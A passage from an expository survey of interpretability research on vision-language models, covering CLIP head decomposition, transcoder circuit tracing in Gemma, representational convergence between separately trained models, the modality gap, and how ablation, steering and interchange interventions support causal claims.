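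This decomposition covers direct contributions only. An early MLP might produce what a later head needs to recognise a triangle, and the method would still count its contribution as close to zero. The method also doesn't break down the text network, so it explains only the image side of the match. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no clear role. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that the formula can't be applied directly to transformers that restrict attention to windows or grids of patches.

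Heads can also be too coarse a unit. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) notes that a CLIP model represents far more concepts than it has heads, so each head has to encode several. The paper therefore splits the embedding of a ResNet-based CLIP model into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

To get smaller units still, one can build circuits out of features. Sparse autoencoders aren't well suited to this. They describe the activations at one point in the network, but between a feature in layer 10 and a feature in layer 12 there are MLPs whose outputs depend on everything they receive. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for the MLP itself. It reads the MLP's input x and learns to reproduce its output:

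$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})\big), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each feature now has a direction that activates it (a row of $W_{enc}$) and a direction that it adds to the token's vector (a column of $W_{dec}$). How strongly a feature influences a later one depends on how well its output direction matches the later feature's input direction. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, explains that this influence is the same for every input if the path runs only through MLPs, but depends on the prompt if the path also runs through attention.

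*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, by Yang, Xiong and colleagues, applies this method to Gemma-3-4B-it. They trained one transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers, each with about 164,000 features, of which 48 are active per token. They trained the transcoders on plain text, captioned images from ImageNet, and questions about images. Transcoders trained on this mixture reproduced the MLPs' outputs better than those trained on text alone, most clearly in the middle layers.

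The researchers then draw a graph for one picture and one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each layer and position, and the likeliest output words. Since a transcoder is only an approximation, each one leaves an error, e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x), and this gets a node of its own so that the graph doesn't hide what the features fail to explain. All the non-linear parts, such as the attention patterns and the normalisation, stay frozen at their values for this prompt. With these parts fixed, each node's input is a plain sum, and the edge from feature s to feature t is

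$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \; f_{dec}^{(s)\top} \, J_{s\to t} \, f_{enc}^{(t)}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of s, $f_{dec}^{(s)}$ is the direction it adds, and $f_{enc}^{(t)}$ is the direction that activates t. The matrix J describes how the frozen network transforms a vector on its way from s to t. The product of the last three terms is called the virtual weight. In this invented example, the target t is a feature for the number five at the end of the prompt.

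| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hand" in an image token | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "how many" in the prompt | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| error nodes | | | −0.3 |
| total | | | 2.9 |

According to the graph, deleting "hand" would lower the input of "five" from 2.9 to 0.9. The result could differ in the running model, because attention might move to another part of the picture and a feature that had just missed the top 48 might become active. The edges are exact for the frozen network but only approximate for the running model, and the approximation gets worse as the change gets larger.

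A full graph is too big to read, so Yang and colleagues keep only enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence on the output, and enough edges to account for 98%. This usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features. People then look at the images and texts that activate each feature most, and at maps of the image encoder's attention. They merge features that seem to have the same function into one node and add up the edges between the merged nodes.

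This last step depends on human judgement, and the choice of examples can bias it. To interpret a graph for a picture of a sea otter, the team added 30 more sea otter pictures to the examples and reported that the features became much easier to interpret. But on a set with so many sea otters, a feature for wet brown fur would look a lot like a feature for sea otters. Adding pictures of wet dogs would help tell the two apart.

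In these graphs, features that combine a thing's appearance with its meaning appear only from about layer 20. The clearest case is the circuit for a picture of Mars, where a general visual feature for planets leads to more specific ones, and then to a single feature that covers both the appearance of Mars and the word. This last feature contributes most to the output. If this is right, the shared features of the second view do exist in Gemma, but as the end product of a circuit that starts with purely visual features. There are exceptions, such as a picture of an addition problem, for which features for numerals were already active in the lower layers.

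### Why a hand with six fingers gets the answer five

Gemma answers 5 when it is shown a hand with six fingers and given the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The supplement to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* traces this answer to a short path. The image tokens activate a visual feature that represents a hand together with the number five, which leads to features for 5 and then to the output "5". The model doesn't seem to count the fingers. It has features that respond to groups of three objects, but the team found no feature for six in the graph, and "6" was no more likely as an answer than "7" or "1".

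They suggest that the image encoder may not represent the sixth finger strongly enough, or that the language model may not use that information. The graph can't distinguish between these causes because it shows only what contributed to this answer, and a sixth finger that had no influence would be missing in either case. The main paper also says that the features for the digit 6 are suppressed, which is hard to reconcile with the supplement, where no such feature was found. Training a simple classifier on the encoder's output for hands with four, five and six fingers would show whether the information reaches the language model.

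One could test the circuit by switching off the hand feature and seeing whether the model stops answering 5. The answer might become less certain, or it might stay the same because other features also lead to 5. The researchers don't report such a test. The main paper refers readers to the appendix for detailed intervention experiments, but the appendix describes four circuits and no interventions on them.

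### What the patching of Mars and Earth shows

The one intervention that they describe in detail uses the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. For feature i with output direction $d_i$, changing its activation from $z_i$ to a chosen value $v_i$ means adding the difference to the token's vector:

$$h \leftarrow h + (v_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, then activated those for Earth that they had found in the circuit for a picture of Earth. The later features changed to ones related to Earth, and so did the answer. They call this circuit patching, and write in their abstract that their framework "proves these circuits are causal and controllable".

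The experiment shows that the features can affect the answer, which a list of matching features could not show. It falls short of proof, partly because it took place in a copy of Gemma that has transcoders in place of all the MLPs and runs without the error terms. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained similar transcoders for the same model in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, and these left about 5% of the variance in an average layer unexplained. Over 34 layers, such errors can add up to a noticeably different model, so the original Gemma might use a path that the copy lacks.

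The team also judged the outcomes by reading them. There is no count of how often a patch worked, and no comparison with patching random features by the same amount. Even a reliable effect would leave the circuit in some doubt, since strongly adding almost any direction associated with Earth could make the model write "Earth". It would be more convincing if the graph predicted the size of the effect in advance, and if suppressing the Mars features alone lowered the probability of "Mars" in the unmodified model. (What an intervention has to show in general is a separate question, which comes up later.)

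The researchers are more careful in their list of limitations, where they say that they studied only one model and that the need for human labelling makes quantitative evaluation difficult to introduce. They also often saw many near-duplicate visual features active in the same graph. For tasks such as arithmetic, they couldn't always distinguish the features that carry out a calculation from those that represent its result.

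### Do transcoders do better than sparse autoencoders?

Damianos and colleagues compared the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active at a time. For a word in a caption, each method gives every image patch a score. The score for one patch is

$$S = \sum_{l}\sum_{i} f_i^{(l)}\,\big(d_i^{(l)} \cdot g^{(l)}\big)$$

where $f_i^{(l)}$ is the strength of feature i at layer l, $d_i^{(l)}$ is its direction, and $g^{(l)}$ is the gradient, which says how the word's score responds to a small change in the MLP's output. They then blanked out the ten patches with the highest scores. In the examples they show, removing the transcoder's patches lowered the probability of the word more than removing the autoencoder's patches did. They conclude that transcoders describe the model's computation more faithfully. But they give no average over the dataset, so it is hard to know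 how typical the examples are.

The formula raises a further problem. Since the gradient is the same for all features in a layer, one can add up the features first:

$$S = \sum_{l}\Big(\sum_{i} f_i^{(l)} d_i^{(l)}\Big)\cdot g^{(l)}$$

The sum in brackets is the reconstruction of the MLP's output, without its constant offset. Transcoders and autoencoders reconstructed this same output almost equally well, leaving 4.9% and 4.8% of the variance unexplained. If the scores are plain sums over all features, as the description suggests, it makes no difference which features each method found. The two sets of patches can differ only because of the reconstruction errors and the offsets. So the comparison is probably weak evidence on whether transcoder features are better units for a circuit. Deleting individual features of each kind would be a more direct test.

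Damianos and colleagues also ran a control they call False Visual Grounding, in which they asked questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" next to an unrelated photograph. Blanking out the patches that the transcoders ranked highest barely changed the answer, but any ranking, even a random one, would give that result because the answer never depended on the picture. The graphs are better evidence, because they had almost no connections from image tokens to the answer, whereas the graphs for captions had clear paths from specific regions. This shows that the method doesn't produce a visual path whenever there is a picture. The researchers report this control only for transcoders, and autoencoders might pass it too.

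They then tested whether the shape of a graph can be used to detect a hallucination. They took 150 of Gemma's answers to tricky questions about images, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated, and computed five measures of the graphs, such as average path length and the distance between tokens. A simple classifier using these measures reached an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most influential measure was the distance between tokens, which averaged 64 for hallucinated answers and 70 for correct ones. That distance also depends on the length of the question and the answer, so part of the signal may be unrelated to circuits.

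Their last finding matters for every circuit that people have labelled by hand. They counted the different caption words on which each feature was active. Only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer were active on a single word, while about half were active on 21 to 100 words. Expecting one word per feature is a strict standard, since a good dog feature should respond to "dog", "dogs" and "puppy" alike. But few concepts have as many as 100 names, so a node labelled "Mars" may well contain features that are also active on many other things.

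## What training contributes to the link

A circuit shows how a trained network gets from a picture to a word, but not why training produced that circuit. Part of the reason may be that the photographs and sentences in the training data describe the same world. A vision model and a language model might therefore develop similar representations even if trained separately. If so, joint training would contribute less to the link between images and text than its success suggests.

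### The convergence hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) present the best-known version of this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They treat images and text as two projections of one underlying reality, and conjecture that networks trained on different data and with different objectives converge on a shared statistical model of it. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Another is that large models are more likely to be able to express the best solution, while small models learn different approximations of it.

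Their main evidence is that the better a language model predicts text, the more it agrees with vision models about which things are similar. They measured this with a mutual nearest-neighbour score. Take n matching images and captions. For each pair i, find the k images closest to its image in the vision model, $\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i)$, and the k captions closest to its caption in the language model, $\mathcal{N}^{b}_k(i)$. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all pairs:

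$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i)\cap\mathcal{N}^{b}_k(i)|}{k}$$

In this invented example with five pairs and k = 2, the vision model groups items by setting, and the language model groups them by kind of thing.

| Pair | Closest images | Closest captions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| poodle on grass | cow, terrier | terrier, cat | 0.5 |
| terrier on sofa | cat, poodle | poodle, cat | 1 |
| cat on sofa | terrier, poodle | terrier, poodle | 1 |
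| cow on grass | poodle, bus | cat, terrier | 0 |
| bus on road | cow, poodle | cow, cat | 0.5 |

The average is 0.6, only 0.1 above chance. Each item has just four possible neighbours, so two lists drawn at random would share half their entries on average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the chance level is k/(n − 1), which is 0.5 here and about 0.01 in the usual set-up with 1,024 pairs and k = 10.

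The score never compares an image vector with a text vector, so it works for two models whose vectors have different lengths, and the modality gap doesn't lower it. For the same reason, a high score doesn't mean that the two models can match a photograph with its caption.

### How much the separate models agree

Gröger and colleagues found that the size of a model can inflate the scores in such comparisons. Researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, they report the highest of 768 scores, which will be higher than a typical score even if every match is due to chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions and repeating the search many times to measure what scores chance produces. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappears for measures that compare the overall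 geometry of two models, but the agreement between nearest neighbours remains.

The size of that agreement depends on how many items are compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama. The score was 0.135 with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and 0.008 with 15 million candidates, with k set to 10 both times. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more, so the measure alone doesn't explain the drop.

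In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's closest match can be a car in the same pose and the language model's a caption about the same make, so their lists of closest matches no longer overlap. When Koepke and colleagues let k, the number of matches compared, grow to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable. The models represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently. Longer captions raised the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text explains only part of the difference.

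Neither criticism establishes what a good score would be. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) provides reference points by applying the same measure to models trained on matching image-text pairs and to two models of the same modality. It uses 1,024 image-caption pairs at a time, with k = 10, from COCO and from DOCCI, which has long, detailed captions. For the separately trained models, it pairs DINOv2 or DINOv3 with a large text embedding model.

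| Models | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| vision and text models trained separately | above 0.3 | above 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.407 | 0.445 |
| two models of one modality | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The separately trained pairs score higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2 on both collections. Two differences in procedure that could have favoured them don't seem to explain the result. First, Herbst and colleagues used the best pair of layers for the separate models but the final layer for the joint ones. Choosing the best layers for CLIP and SigLIP 2 as well raised their scores by at most 0.016. Second, CLIP's text network can't read a long DOCCI caption in one piece. But the separate pairs also lead on COCO, where captions are short, and the order stayed the same when the team shortened the DOCCI captions.

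The order depends on the data. On the short and noisy Wikipedia captions, CLIP scores 0.199, while DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B reach 0.143. Caption quality also affects whether better language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent models on Wikipedia captions. On DOCCI, Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between 21 language models' scores on a general knowledge test and their agreement with DINOv3. The correlation was still 0.59 when captions were cut to a tenth of their length. They found no significant correlation for mathematical problems.

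These results don't show that joint training is useless. The text models in the separately trained pairs are much larger than CLIP's text network and learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. Comparing the same two encoders before and after training on matching images and text would. CLIP can also rank captions for a photograph directly, while DINOv3 and a text model need a further mapping to do so.

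The result supports the earlier warning that an image feature and a text feature can be active on the same pairs without any joint training. One could test whether this explains the correlation of 0.67 for CLIP's baseball features by training one autoencoder on DINOv3's image vectors and another on a text model's caption vectors, then looking for a baseball pair. If that pair's correlation were about as high, CLIP's 0.67 would reflect the subject matter of the photographs and captions. Without a baseline from separately trained models, any other score for matching features could have the same explanation. Cosines between image and text directions are an exception, because separate models have no common space in which to compute them.

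### Linear maps between frozen models

If separate models already agree to some degree, a simple mapping might be enough to connect them. Merullo and colleagues showed this in 2022. According to Huh and colleagues, a single linear projection from a vision model into a language model was enough to produce good captions and answers about images. LLaVA's first training stage and Venhoff and colleagues' model use the same approach, with both networks frozen.

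People often take this success as a sign that the two models have the same geometry, but a linear map requires less than that. Suppose a vision model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "wolf" as (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8, while a language model uses (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. The two models disagree about how similar the animals are, yet this matrix translates one into the other exactly:

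$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -4/3 \\ 0 & 5/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix also handles a picture of both animals, since it translates a sum of directions into the sum of their translations. Such a matrix exists for any set of concepts whose directions in the vision model are linearly independent, wherever their directions lie in the language model. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the two models need some common structure. For example, if the vision model's direction for "poodle" is the sum of those for "dog" and "curly hair", the matrix must translate it into the sum of the language model's directions for "dog" and "curly hair". This helps only if the language model can use that sum to represent a poodle.

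A rotation is a stricter kind of linear map because it preserves all angles. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) contains a theorem about when separately trained models differ only by a rotation. The theorem requires both modalities to show the same world, and the training pairs within each modality to relate the same states of that world. Ordinary captions are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly because they leave out much of what a photograph shows. The paper also reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size, and concludes that predicting the next word is an inefficient way to get alignment. If so, alignment depends on the training objective as well as the data.

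Dalvi and Honavar (2026), in *Hyperdimensional Cross-Modal Alignment of Frozen Language and Image Models*, use no gradient training. They turn image and text vectors into lists of 50,000 values of 1 or −1 and multiply the list for a picture, entry by entry, with the list for the caption so far. For each possible next word, they combine the products from its training examples into one stored list. To caption a new picture, they repeatedly choose the word whose stored list is closest to the current product. They report performance comparable to that of models trained end to end, on metrics that don't rely only on comparison with human captions.

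The method doesn't need vision and language models to be similar, although the paper presents it as building on that similarity. It converts images and text with different random projections and stores an association between them, much like a lookup table. It would also work if the two models organised the world differently, as long as each model gave similar inputs similar vectors.

All these cases still require matching images and captions, if only to fit the map or fill the table. A map also can't restore information the image encoder has discarded, so if the encoder gives poodles and terriers the same vector, the map can't separate them. Joint training can change which distinctions the encoder keeps and lead the language model to use ones it previously didn't.

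### Why the modality gap arises

Joint training leaves a gap between the two modalities, even though it should bring matching images and captions together. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists the competing explanations. Liang and colleagues blame the random starting weights, which put each encoder's outputs into a separate narrow cone, and think the contrastive loss then preserves the separation. Others blame the loss itself, its temperature, mismatched pairs or training that ends too soon. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) blame the data, because captions contain less information than images. The caption "a dog" fits thousands of photographs, so much of what an image encoder could represent has no counterpart in the text.

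Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, worked out how the loss can preserve an initial gap. Training pulls each caption towards its own image and pushes it away from a weighted average of all the images. Early on, this pushes back the captions closest to the images and pulls forward those furthest away, so each cluster becomes flat in the direction of the gap. Every image is then the same distance g from every caption in that direction. The pull is g, and the push is also g if the weights add up to one, so the two cancel. Training continues to match images and captions in all other directions but no longer changes the gap. However, the weights add up to one only late in training, and then only approximately. The simulations also move a few free points instead of training a network.

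Mager and colleagues tested whether the gap can form without an initial separation. They trained two encoders on two altered versions of the same handwritten digit and gave both encoders identical starting weights. The embeddings were not separated at the start, and neither input contained systematically less information than the other. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated immediately and ended 0.75 apart. At 0.09, the distance was only 0.07. A gap can therefore form without different starting weights or uninformative captions, though both could still make CLIP's gap larger.

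Their explanation concerns the mistakes that a model can't avoid. If the best wrong caption is more similar to a photograph than the right one, the loss at a low temperature is roughly

$$\frac{a_{\text{wrong}} - a_{\text{right}}}{\tau}$$

where $a_{\text{wrong}}$ and $a_{\text{right}}$ are the two similarities. With values of 0.35 and 0.30 and a temperature of 0.01, the loss is about 5. Halving all differences between similarities reduces it to 2.5. Photographs that the model ranks correctly lose little, because a lead of 0.1 over a rival is nearly as good as 0.2 at this temperature. Bunching all the similarities together therefore pays. However, adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the loss, so the argument doesn't explain why they bunch together at a low value instead of near 1. The experiment is more convincing than the theory here.

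### Changing the training and measuring the result

Mager and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on COCO in several ways. In one version, they raised the temperature to 0.70. In others, they swapped the image and text embeddings of some pairs before computing the loss, so the loss also compared some images with other images and some captions with other captions. A gap between image and text embeddings then raises the loss, because two unrelated images in the same region have more similar embeddings than an image and its own caption.

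| Training | Gap | Image-to-text Recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Raising the temperature closed the gap between image and text embeddings but ruined the matching. Swapping 1% of the pairs removed most of the gap and left retrieval unchanged. The size of the gap and the quality of the link can therefore vary independently, so explaining one doesn't explain the other. These models all started from a CLIP model that already had a gap, so training from scratch might give different numbers.

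Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-wise Semantics*, added two terms to the contrastive loss. One pulls each image and its caption together, and the other spreads the midpoints of the pairs apart. On COCO, this cut the modality gap from 0.47 to 0.03 and raised the mean cosine similarity of matching pairs from 0.34 to 0.77. V-measure, which measures how well the embeddings cluster by subject, rose from 13.0 to 23.6. They describe retrieval as mostly unaffected, but Recall@1 on COCO fell from 74.6% to 70.3%.

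They attribute the better clusters to the smaller gap, but another of their results makes this doubtful. Fixing the temperature alone had already reduced the gap by three quarters, to 0.12, and the V-measure stayed at 13.0. If the gap were the main obstacle, the V-measure should have improved. The new loss terms may instead improve the clusters directly, by changing how the pairs are arranged.

Chowers and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the trained model unchanged. They shifted all text embeddings towards the images, using only the part of the gap that is at right angles to the differences between texts. They proved that this shift can't change which text is closest to an image, and in their tests accuracy stayed the same. After the shift, fewer answers changed when the researchers added random errors to the text embeddings or stored the embeddings with less precision. The shift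 also raised accuracy when answers to questions about pictures were reworded, although rewording doesn't meet the assumptions of their proof.

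## What evidence would support a causal claim

To show that a model uses a feature, researchers must find out what would happen if the feature were absent or had a different strength. In a dual encoder, they can calculate part of the answer exactly, without an experiment, because the score of an image and a caption is a dot product.

### What the dot product already settles

Let x be the embedding of a photograph and y the embedding of a caption. If the photograph has image feature i at strength $z_i$, removing the feature means subtracting $z_i d_i$ from x, and the score changes by

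$$(x - z_i d_i)\cdot y - x\cdot y = -z_i\,(d_i\cdot y)$$

One can also remove text feature j from the caption. Let s be the original score, $s_{-i}$ and $s_{-j}$ the scores after one removal, and $s_{-ij}$ the score after both. Then

$$s - s_{-i} - s_{-j} + s_{-ij} = z_i z_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The left-hand side is the drop in the image-caption score from removing i, plus the drop from removing j, minus the drop from removing both. The right-hand side is the pair's bridge score for this one image and caption, before averaging. A bridge score is already causal in a narrow sense, because it is the part of the image-caption score that disappears whichever of the two features is removed.

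However, retrieval depends on comparisons between captions, and the dogs-and-cars example shows how much this matters. The table lists a dog photograph's scores after various changes to its features.

| Change to the dog photograph | Score with dog caption | Score with car caption |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| always-on image feature deleted | 0.6 | 0 |
| dog image feature deleted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
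| dog image feature set to its average over all photographs (0.5) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Deleting the dog feature makes the two captions tie, but deleting the always-on feature leaves the ranking unchanged, even though its pair has the highest bridge score. A high bridge score therefore does not predict an effect on retrieval.

The covariance version correctly predicts the change in the average margin but not in the ranking. Deleting the dog feature and setting it to its average both lower the average margin by 0.15, which is the dog pair's entry in the covariance table. With the feature fixed at its average of 0.5 in every photograph, however, CLIP would still rank all the captions correctly, because the car feature is now enough to tell the two apart. The dog caption would beat the car caption by 0.8 to 0.5 for dog photographs, and the car caption would win by 1.1 to 0.8 for car photographs. The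 effect of removing a feature therefore depends on the value that replaces it.

This arithmetic covers only the last step of the model. It doesn't explain how the encoder turned the pixels of a dog into a dog feature of strength 1, or why training led it to do so.

The dictionary fails to reconstruct part of the original embedding, and this remainder may contain more information about the dog. Subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the original embedding leaves the remainder in place, so if the photograph still matches its caption, either the feature doesn't matter to the match or the dictionary captured only part of the information about the dog. Working with reconstructions avoids this ambiguity, but the result then applies to the reconstructions rather than the original embeddings.

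Even the last step of a generative model is not a dot product with a caption, so researchers have to measure every effect. Among the usual experiments, removing a feature gives the weakest evidence. Keeping only the named features, swapping a feature's value between inputs, and predicting the size of an effect in advance support progressively stronger claims.

### Removing a feature

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary. For a dual encoder, researchers can remove the feature from the embeddings of photographs that were not in the dictionary's training data, then count how often the right caption still ranks first. Dhimoïla and colleagues did this with all single-modality features at once, but they used reconstructed embeddings rather than the originals.

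An ablation needs a comparison with other features, because removing almost any feature does some damage. The usual comparison is with random features of equal energy, but energy is an average over the dataset. A surfboard feature may have the same energy as the banana feature but zero strength on every photograph of bananas. Deleting it from those photographs changes nothing, which makes the banana feature look important by comparison. A fairer control removes features that are active on the same photographs at about the same strength, or subtracts random directions of the same length.

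Mismatched pairs provide another control. If the feature represents bananas, removing it should lower the scores of banana captions more than those of surfboard captions. Researchers should also repeat the ablation on the unmodified model, because replacing embeddings with reconstructions lowers retrieval performance even before a feature is removed.

If the ablation has no effect, the feature may still matter. Another feature may contain the same information, as the car feature did in the example, or later parts of the network may compensate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on language models in which normally inactive backup components become active when researchers remove another component. Compensation can't happen at the output of a dual encoder, where only the dot product remains, but it can happen inside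 either encoder or in LLaVA's language model. Holding the later components at their original values during the ablation would show how much they had compensated.

### Keeping only the named features

The complementary experiment tests whether a set of features is sufficient by keeping those features as they are and setting all others to their averages. In the dogs-and-cars example, when only the dog image feature is kept, dog photographs favour the dog caption by 1.1 to 0.8, and car photographs favour the car caption by 0.8 to 0.5. The photographs also favoured the correct captions when only the dog feature was set to its average. The dog feature is therefore sufficient but not necessary, as is the car feature, so neither experiment can replace the other.

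The control is a random set with the same number of features and similar strengths on the test inputs, because any large enough set will pass the test. The part of the embedding that the features don't capture is again a problem. If it is kept, it may produce the result instead of the features, and if it is removed, even a good set of features may fail.

Researchers can also test whether adding something to a model is enough to produce a behaviour. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning made a vision-language model pay slightly more attention to image tokens and answer visual questions better. They then added a constant to the attention on image tokens in the original model, without any training, and recovered part of the improvement. This shows that extra attention can produce some of the gain, but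 it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning produces the gain in the same way. They also chose the constants by grid search, which favours large effects.

### Changing CLIP's features inside LLaVA

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment of this kind on an image feature, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on patch vectors from layer 22 of the CLIP image encoder used in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then set one feature to a chosen value in every patch vector, decoded the result, and passed it to LLaVA's language model, which they left unchanged.

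To insert a concept, they raised a feature's value and gave LLaVA tasks such as inventing a new holiday. To suppress one, they set the feature to a negative value and asked LLaVA to describe pictures that normally activate it. They did this for 100 features, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. For comparison, they used difference-in-means steering, which steers along the difference between two average activations.

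| Outcome | Autoencoder feature | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| inserted concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| answer still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| suppressed concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| description of unrelated images stayed correct | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The insertion results alone could mean that the difference-in-means edit was stronger, since it inserted the concept more often and disrupted the task more often. The suppression results are harder to explain this way, because both methods removed the concept equally often but editing the autoencoder features did much less damage to other content.

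In another test, Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for one word describing it. They set each of 1,000 features in turn to 100 and used CLIP to measure how similar the word was to the 16 images that activate the feature most. The average similarity rose from 0.212 without steering to 0.259, which Pach and colleagues describe as a relative gain of 22%. The increase is about half the difference between the scores for random pairs of images and class names (0.185) and correct pairs (0.283). Because random pairs score below 0.212, random words would have lowered the similarity. The features must therefore push LLaVA towards their own content and not just towards naming any object.

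This is good evidence that a direction in the image encoder can change what the language model writes, but weaker evidence that LLaVA uses the feature in the same way on ordinary pictures. A strength of 100 in every patch may be far outside the normal range, and a pencil in an ordinary picture does not fill every patch. The main comparison was with another steering method, not with random directions of the same length.

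A feature's effects can also differ from the inputs that activate it. Pach and colleagues report that a feature that activates on golden retrievers can make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, and that some features have no clear effect. Their experiment also doesn't test the link between CLIP's image and text networks, because LLaVA doesn't contain the text network.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

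An interchange intervention replaces a feature's value with the value it had on another input, and so tests a more specific hypothesis than clamping it to 100. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) sets out the theory. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm and assigns each variable to a part of the network. The researcher then runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies one part's value from the source run into the base run, and compares the output with what the algorithm predicts for the same swap.

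Suppose the algorithm writes a caption from two variables, one for the animal and one for the place. The base picture shows a dog on grass, and the source picture shows a cat on a sofa.

| What the swapped part represents | Caption after the swap |
|---|---|
| the animal only | a cat on grass |
| the whole scene | a cat on a sofa |
| nothing that affects the caption | a dog on grass |

Removing the part could show only that the dog disappears from the caption. Swapping it can also show that the part determines which animal appears without affecting the place. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. Agreement is rarely complete in large networks, so researchers usually look for an approximate match, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains.

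The activation patching in BLIP and LLaVA and the circuit patching of Mars and Earth both replaced activations with values from a second input. The steering experiment on COCO images instead added a direction without taking its value from a second input.

Some swaps should change nothing, such as copying the animal feature from a picture of another dog. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated states as a control. According to the paper, evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

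### When a part has more effect than the whole

Researchers often look for a direction in a model's internal state that changes the output as intended when swapped. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the direction to do this. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out that swapping such a direction often has a larger effect than copying the entire internal state. On one benchmark for language models, the trained direction typically scores two to three times as high as the full copy.

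They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, most of the excess over the whole state's effect disappeared.

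They studied only language models, but the problem is easy to reproduce in a dual encoder, where the effects add up exactly. Suppose the image and text directions for "dog" have a cosine of 0.6, and each is split as before into a shared part and a remainder found only in its own modality. We then copy the dog from one photograph into an otherwise identical photograph with no dog.

| What is copied | Change in score with the caption "a dog" |
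|---|---|
| the whole embedding | 0.60 |
| the shared part only | 0.60 |
| the direction halfway between the two remainders | 0.20 |
| the direction of their difference | −0.20 |
| the direction halfway between the image and text directions for "dog" | 0.80 |

The last direction, midway between images and text, has a third more effect than the whole embedding, and no other single direction has a larger effect. A search for the largest effect would therefore find this direction, which looks like a shared feature, even if the dictionary with separate image and text features described CLIP better. So a large effect from a learned direction is poor evidence that CLIP links images and text through shared features.

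The 0.20 in the third row is stranger, because the image-only remainder doesn't affect any caption's score and no photograph contains the text-only remainder. Copying a value along the direction halfway between them still raises the score, because variation in the image-only remainder activates the text-only remainder.

Makelov and colleagues described this effect in language models as an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The second value is normally 0, so the output is x and comes entirely from the third value. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher copies in the activation from a run with input 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two values. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), so the output changes to 5 even though the third value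 stays the same.

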